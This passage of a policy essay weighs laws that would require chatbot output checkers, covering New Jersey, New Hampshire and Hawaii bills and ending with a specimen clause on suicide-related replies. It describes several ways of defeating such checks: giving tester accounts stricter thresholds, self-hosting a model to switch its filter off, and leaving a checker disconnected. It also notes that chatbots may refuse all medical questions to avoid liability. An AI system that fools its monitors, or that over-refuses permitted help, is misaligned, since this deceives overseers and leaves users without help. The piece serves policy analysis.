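A5607 also requires providers to assess their chatbots for risks every month and reduce those risks under rules from the attorney general. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000. An Assembly committee approved the bill on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it is now before the appropriations committee. Paul Kanitra, the Republican who abstained, compared the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire. Members also questioned its geographic scope.

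The groups behind the model bill compare chatbots to phone chargers that catch fire. The comparison supports their view that a company should pay for the harm its product does, but a chatbot, unlike a charger, has to handle any question a stranger types into it. The easiest way for a chatbot company to avoid liability is to refuse all medical questions. The bill makes the company pay for a dangerous answer, but someone who takes the wrong drug after getting no answer would have a much weaker claim.

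New Jersey is also considering A5090, which would make generative AI platforms pay $20,000 each time they fail to prevent certain harmful conduct. Giella notes that this bill has a defence for companies that made reasonable efforts. Using a checker would be useful evidence for that defence, but it would not affect whether a provider is liable for an injury under A5607.

New Hampshire already has a far narrower chatbot liability law. New Hampshire General Court's *HB 143* (2025), in force since January, makes a chatbot's operator liable only if it knows, when it directs a message to a child, that the message is intended to encourage the child to imminently do one of five things: engage in sexual conduct, make sexual images, use drugs or alcohol illegally, self-harm or commit a violent crime. The law wouldn't help the woman in the example, because she is an adult who took a legal medicine.

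It would rarely help a child either, because an operator doesn't normally know about or intend a particular answer. A checker could even increase the operator's risk. If the checker flagged a message and staff released it anyway, the record would be some evidence that the operator knew, whereas an operator that checked nothing could truthfully say it knew nothing.

The final text of the law gives the attorney general "the sole right of action", although the law's official title and Future of Privacy Forum both describe it as giving affected people a right to sue. Before suing, the attorney general must give the operator 90 days to fix the problem. If a case succeeds, the child or parent is due at least $1,000 per violation.

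Other proposals would make parts of a claim easier to prove. One New York bill would have courts presume that a chatbot caused or contributed to self-harm it had encouraged, unless the company showed otherwise. Another, S7263, would hold companies liable for harmful answers from chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals (New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

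### Does a mandate weaken incentives?

Critics of a mandate argue that companies will do only the legal minimum. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much compliance protects a company in court.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot would cause $1 million of injuries a year without a checker. The certified checker misses 10% of the dangerous answers, which leaves $100,000 of injuries. A better one misses 5% and costs $30,000 more a year. The upgrade is worth buying, because it prevents $50,000 of injuries for $30,000.

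If compliance is a full defence, the pharmacy pays for no injuries with either checker, so upgrading would only cost it money. If the pharmacy is liable regardless of care, the upgrade saves it $50,000 in damages, so it buys the better checker. If compliance is only evidence, the pharmacy has to guess what a jury would do. If upgrading would count as enough care to avoid liability, the upgrade pays for itself as long as injured users who sue over the cheaper checker would win more than 30% of the time. All of this assumes that every injured user sues, but many never learn that the chatbot was wrong, which weakens every kind of liability.

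Supporters reply that a mandate gives courts a clear minimum. Without one, each jury has to decide how good a checker should be, and a company can't know in advance whether it has done enough. Research on doctors suggests that clearer standards change behaviour. Michael Frakes (2013) found that when American states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards, the gap between those states' treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30–50%. But he found no sign that patients' health changed, so a standard can make companies behave alike without making anyone safer.

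The benefit also depends on the standard being specific. None of the AI laws in force sets a maximum miss rate for a checker. A court could use these laws to establish that a company needed some protection, but it would still need expert witnesses and a jury to decide whether a checker that misses one dangerous answer in ten is good enough.

The critics' argument is therefore strong against a law that gives a company a full defence because its checker passed a weak test. It is fairly weak against a mandate that still lets injured people argue that the company should have done more. A full defence is easier to justify if the government has tested the company's checker, at the threshold the company uses, on the kind of output that caused the injury. Even then, the defence should lapse when the company changes the main model, because the checker may miss far more of the new model's mistakes.

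## What could lawmakers require instead, and who supports which option?

Lawmakers have four main options. They could require a specific kind of checker on every AI service, require checkers only for a few severe harms, set a maximum error rate and let companies choose the method, or impose no technical duty and rely on liability and disclosure. None of the American groups discussed below asks for a specific kind of checker on every service. Child-safety and consumer groups mostly want bans on specific chatbot behaviour and a right to sue. Google wants a common minimum, with exceptions for some of its own products. All four options are designed for models run by companies, so they do little about open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

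Many of the clearest statements come from this year's written testimony on Hawaii's chatbot safety bill, SB 3001, which drew responses from most sides. The Senate's file for 10 February opens with *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026) and also contains Google's requests. The House's file for 18 March opens with a letter from the Department of Education (2026) and also contains testimony from campaigners and trade groups.

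### A named checker for every service

The best argument for a universal mandate is that companies could reach technical compliance quickly if the rule required products that already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four companies already filter outputs or sell tools for doing so. A universal rule also spares the regulator from deciding which services are risky.

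The four companies' filters work differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic filters on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, which the customer's software has to call separately. Google lets customers choose one of five thresholds for each of four kinds of harm. All of these would satisfy a law that required only "an output filter", even Google's at its most permissive setting. If the law instead specified one company's design, the other three would have to rebuild theirs.

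A universal duty would also cover many services where the harm rarely occurs. CTIA, which represents wireless carriers, asked Hawaii to exempt chatbots that only answer questions about billing and products from SB 3001. NetChoice, another industry group, objected that the bill could cover tutoring tools and accessibility software. The bill didn't specify a checker, so their objection would be stronger against a law that did.

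Drivers strongly opposed a similar design mandate in the 1970s. For the 1974 model year, a federal rule led American carmakers to install a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat sometimes triggered it. Congress ended the requirement within about a year, although seat belts save lives.

### A checker only for severe harms

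Hawaii's State Council on Mental Health, which advises the state, argued for a narrower duty. It told the House committee that chatbots may help some people in mild distress but respond unevenly, and sometimes unsafely, in a crisis. It therefore wanted lawmakers to require "clear safeguards in high-risk contexts" while leaving room for innovation.

Even a rare harm can affect many people. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for AI accountability, cited OpenAI's research from October 2025. The research found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people.

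A narrow rule is also easier to defend in court, provided it defines its terms. Hawaii's attorney general advised that the bill's limits on sexually explicit content for minors were less open to challenge, partly because the bill defined sexually explicit conduct. The attorney general also recommended deleting a ban on "statements that simulate emotional dependence", because the phrase was vague and the ban might restrict protected speech. The same vagueness would be a problem for a classifier, since the people labelling its training examples would often disagree.

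Some child-safety campaigners worry most about emotional manipulation, which checkers are poor at spotting. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, opposed SB 3001 because it would still let a chatbot tell a child that it had missed them, or present itself as the child's girlfriend or boyfriend. He wanted the bill to ban techniques that foster emotional dependency. A mandate limited to what checkers do well would leave out much of what his group cares about.

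Narrow requirements can also be contentious. California's SB 300 would require companion chatbots to avoid sexually explicit material and direct sexual suggestions in conversations with minors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Behavioral Health Association supports the bill, while several industry groups, including TechNet, oppose it.

Experts on severe AI risks have rated filtering fairly highly, though not as highly as some other measures. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists, including experts on biological and other weapons, about 27 measures. The table shows how many agreed that each listed measure would effectively reduce risk, with ranges across four areas: critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear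 threats.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The researchers recommended eight measures as priorities, including filtering. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. The main doubts about a filtering mandate concern those assumptions, so the results can't settle whether it would work in practice. Only about 8% of the experts came from industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer and larger survey of 272 experts, ranks risks rather than measures against them.

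### An error limit with independent tests

Two groups with little else in common have made arguments that favour an error limit. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the free-market Reason Foundation, asked for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements". The Young People's Alliance wanted Hawaii's law to be "outcome-based instead of intent-based", so that a company couldn't escape responsibility by saying it had meant no harm. A published error limit could satisfy both, because a company would know in advance what it had to achieve, and its intentions wouldn't matter.

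Reason also wanted requirements based on "concrete product features", which is closer to a design mandate. A start-up's lawyer may well prefer such requirements because anyone can confirm that a feature exists, whereas a company can fail a test despite trying hard to pass.

Companies can also cheat on tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI company could apply a stricter threshold to the tester's account, so testers would have to run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts.

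NetChoice's strongest objection, which it made to Hawaii's legislators, is that companies will experiment less if every change to a safety feature brings new reporting duties and legal risk. A law could reduce this problem by allowing urgent fixes immediately and requiring tests afterwards.

A performance standard also needs a regulator that understands the test. Hawaii's consumer protection office asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator to help enforce SB 3001, which set no error limit. The request is in the House's file for 24 March, which also contains a letter from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). A small state would probably have to rely on outside testers or share them with other states.

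### Liability or disclosure without a technical duty

Winters and colleagues, who wrote the model bill behind New Jersey's strict liability proposal, want companies to pay for the injuries their chatbots cause. They work for the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC and the children's group Fairplay. The bill's supporters range from National Nurses United to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The best argument for their approach is that lawmakers don't need to guess which safeguard will work, because the company, which knows its product best, has to pay when the product fails.

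The model bill allows a checker but doesn't require one. It restricts how companies may profile users from their conversations, but exempts processing chat logs to keep users safe. An attorney general could perhaps also use the bill's rule-making powers to set an error limit without new legislation.

A milder option is to require disclosure. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's SB 53, which lets frontier AI companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence about risks. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say. Ziosi and colleagues argue that regulating too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm, so the law should first produce better evidence.

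This is a strong argument against writing today's checkers into law, but disclosure mostly helps future users. The report acknowledges that SB 53 shouldn't be the last step. The law applies to frontier developers, so it wouldn't reveal much about a small companion app built on someone else's model. Readers may want to bear in mind that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. However, New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53.

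### Google's part in the chatbot bills

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted chatbot bills in 34 states. Companies have an interest in making these laws alike and in what the laws leave out. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled an Oregon law, with three changes that favoured companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited injured users' ability to sue and narrowed when a company had to treat someone as a minor.

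Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer thought some coordination was likely but didn't show that Google wrote the bills, and Google didn't respond to its questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers.

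Google's testimony in Hawaii shows what it wanted there. The company supported SB 3001 as a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry, but asked the Senate committees to

- remove AI systems built into other products,
- remove people who use a chatbot without an account,
- delete a provision that it read as allowing private lawsuits, and
- require reminders that the chatbot isn't human every three hours instead of every hour.

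Google said the bill shouldn't cover products such as Google Maps and the Gemini assistant in Google Docs. This seems reasonable for a tool that summarises documents, but Jaisimha warned in March that the bill's wording would exempt Gemini and Meta AI altogether. The text at the time excluded any "feature within another software application", which might well exempt Meta AI inside WhatsApp, though it is harder to see how it would exempt Gemini's own app.

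Not all industry groups followed Google. CCIA (2026), a trade association to which Google belongs, opposed SB 3001 because of its "vague and subjective definitions". Five of the six states now have companion-chatbot laws. Hawaii's law lacks the business exceptions that Tobey and colleagues found in the others, so companies evidently didn't get everything they wanted.

The dispute matters for any checker mandate because exemptions can do more damage than a high miss rate. If a law requires an excellent checker but exempts chatbots inside messaging apps, it doesn't protect a teenager who uses one of those chatbots.

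### What a mandate can't reach

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, from output filters and usage limits to cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in its products. Of the other five, two could be ready in two or three years, two need substantial research and one is speculative.

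The 15 mechanisms seem much weaker once someone tries to defeat them. Ansari considered 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. The table shows how many mechanisms would be adequate against some of these adversaries.

| Adversary | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
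| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with a state's resources | 3 |
| Deployer with a state's resources | 0 |

Output filtering is adequate against only two of the 12 adversaries, a user and a deployer with few resources. It partly works against five others and fails against the remaining five. A capable deployer can self-host the model and turn the filter off.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not test results. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but didn't rate them against adversaries. Ansari also deliberately gave low scores against people who retrain a model. Retraining can remove a model's own refusals, but a separate checker on a company's servers can still block the output. So a checker mandate might work somewhat better than the ratings suggest when a company hosts a retrained model for its customers.

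No checker mandate can reach open-weight models on private computers, and this gap will grow as those models approach the abilities of the best closed ones. Ansari's fallback for these models is to regulate the chips they run on, a far more intrusive policy than a rule for chatbot companies.

It is easier to regulate businesses that offer open-weight models to the public, and the cloud companies that host those models. Google's cloud already uses its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filters, to check pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse images. Many countries have no leading AI developers or large data centres to regulate, so rules on services may be their only practical option.

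Regulators also need to know that a checker runs on every output. Some chips can isolate a program and produce cryptographic proof of what ran. Ansari expects this technology to be usable for AI models within two or three years if providers build it into their products. In principle, it could also be applied to the checker, which would expose a company that had left its checker disconnected, as TD Bank did with its transaction monitor.

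### Small companies and the sellers of checkers

Aidgentic, a small firm that builds AI tools for local businesses, opposed SB 3001 because it would make deployers responsible for models they don't control. Its chief operating officer, Coltrane Kubo, compared this to blaming a website builder for a flaw in the web browser. He wrote that a deployer has "no technical capacity to guarantee" that a model never produces harmful output.

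Kubo is right that Aidgentic can't retrain GPT or Claude, and no checker can guarantee perfection. But a small deployer can send a model's answers through a moderation service before showing them to users, and OpenAI's is free. A duty to use a checker with a known error rate would be much easier to meet than a duty to guarantee perfection.

Testing would be the bigger burden. If an independent test costs $100,000, a service with two million users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 2,000 users pays $50 per user. The obvious solution is to test each combination of model and checker once and let every deployer rely on the result.

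That would save small companies money but give more power over them to the sellers of certified checkers, which would often be the same companies that sell the models. A developer could charge extra for its certified checker or refuse to let customers use a rival's. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by accepting any checker that passes, requiring developers to let customers connect other certified checkers, and publishing old test cases for new suppliers to practise on.

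Lawmakers could also delay a duty until software makes compliance cheap enough, an idea Ansari attributes to O'Keefe and Frazier. For example, a law could exempt small deployers until at least two suppliers offer a certified checker below a set price.

### A specimen clause

The clause below covers only chatbot replies that encourage a suicidal user to attempt suicide or explain how to do it. The harm is severe, and clinicians can label examples of such replies with reasonable consistency. Twelve states already require chatbots to detect suicidal users, but none sets a limit on detection errors. The numbers in the clause are proposals and don't come from an existing law.

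1. This section covers any chatbot output that encourages a user to attempt suicide, or gives practical instructions for it, after the user has expressed suicidal thoughts in the same conversation.
2. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must run a checker that misses no more than 38 of 1,000 covered outputs in the official test.
3. The checker must wrongly flag no more than 38 of 50,000 ordinary permitted outputs, and no more than 29 of 2,000 permitted outputs addressed to people who have expressed suicidal thoughts.
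4. Clinicians appointed by the health department write and label the test cases. They replace at least half of the cases each year and keep the current ones secret.
5. A tester chosen by the state, and paid from a fee on companies, tests the checker at the settings used for the public. The tester also tries to obtain covered outputs through ordinary user accounts.
6. The tester turns the checker off, collects 300 covered outputs from the main model and gives them to the checker, which must miss no more than 21. A company may rely on another company's results for the same model, checker and settings.
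7. When the checker blocks an output, the service must show crisis contacts, say that an automated check intervened and offer a review. A second checker of a different design must review the output at once, and a trained person must do so within a day.
8. A company must report any covered output that it learns has reached a user within 15 days, without identifying the user. Every three months, it must publish how many outputs it blocked, reviewed and released.
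9. This section expires three years after the first official test.

The pass marks correspond to maximum error rates of 5% for misses, 0.1% for false positives in ordinary conversations, 2% for false positives in conversations with suicidal users, and 10% for misses on the main model's own failures. They are stricter than those rates because a bad checker can do well on a sample by chance. A checker with a true miss rate of 5% on covered outputs would pass the test of 1,000 only about 5% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time.

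| Term | What it is meant to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered outputs | Blocking novels, medical texts and conversations about grief | Users who hide their intentions get no protection |
| Miss limit | A filter that is installed but catches little | Up to one in 20 covered outputs may lawfully get through |
| False-positive limits | Blocking every mention of death | Companies must improve the classifier, not just lower its threshold |
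| Secret test set | Training a checker to pass known questions | About 750 hours of clinicians' time for a full set |
| Independent tester | Companies marking their own work | Fees, and delays if there are too few testers |
| Test on the model's own failures | A checker with the same blind spots as the model | A new test for each major version of the model |
| Review | Leaving a wrongly blocked user without an answer | Staff, and extra chances for attackers to probe the checker |
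| Incident reports | Failures that nobody outside the company hears about | A reason for companies not to look for failures |
| Expiry | Keeping an outdated method in law | Uncertainty for suppliers, and another round of lobbying |

The estimate for clinicians' time assumes that three clinicians spend five minutes on each of the 3,000 cases involving suicidal users. Ordinary conversations need much less expertise.

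The lower false-positive limit looks achievable, since Anthropic's weapons checker refuses only about 0.05% of real queries, though results may differ for suicide. The 2% limit matters more to the people the clause is meant to protect. If 1.2 million suicidal users each received one permitted answer, a checker at that limit would wrongly block 24,000 of those answers. Some of them might have helped, which is why the clause requires an immediate second check.

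Clause 6 requires a measured difference between the checker and the model, rather than different suppliers, because two companies' models often make the same mistakes. Measuring the difference would also expose a company that had trained its model to produce harm the checker can't detect. A very safe model might not produce 300 covered outputs, however hard the tester tries. The law could then let the tester stop after a fixed number of attempts and excuse the company from this part, since the checker has few chances to miss anything when the model rarely fails.

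The reporting rule is meant to address another of NetChoice's objections, that publishing details of a safety system shows attackers how to evade it. Companies would publish only totals, and the regulator would keep the missed outputs confidential. The narrow definition would also help answer a complaint that the law is vague. But the clause still regulates speech by its content, so an American court might strike it down.

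The three-year period starts with the first test because the state has to appoint clinicians, write the cases and find a tester before it can enforce anything. If the period started when the law passed, much of it could be over before any checker was tested.
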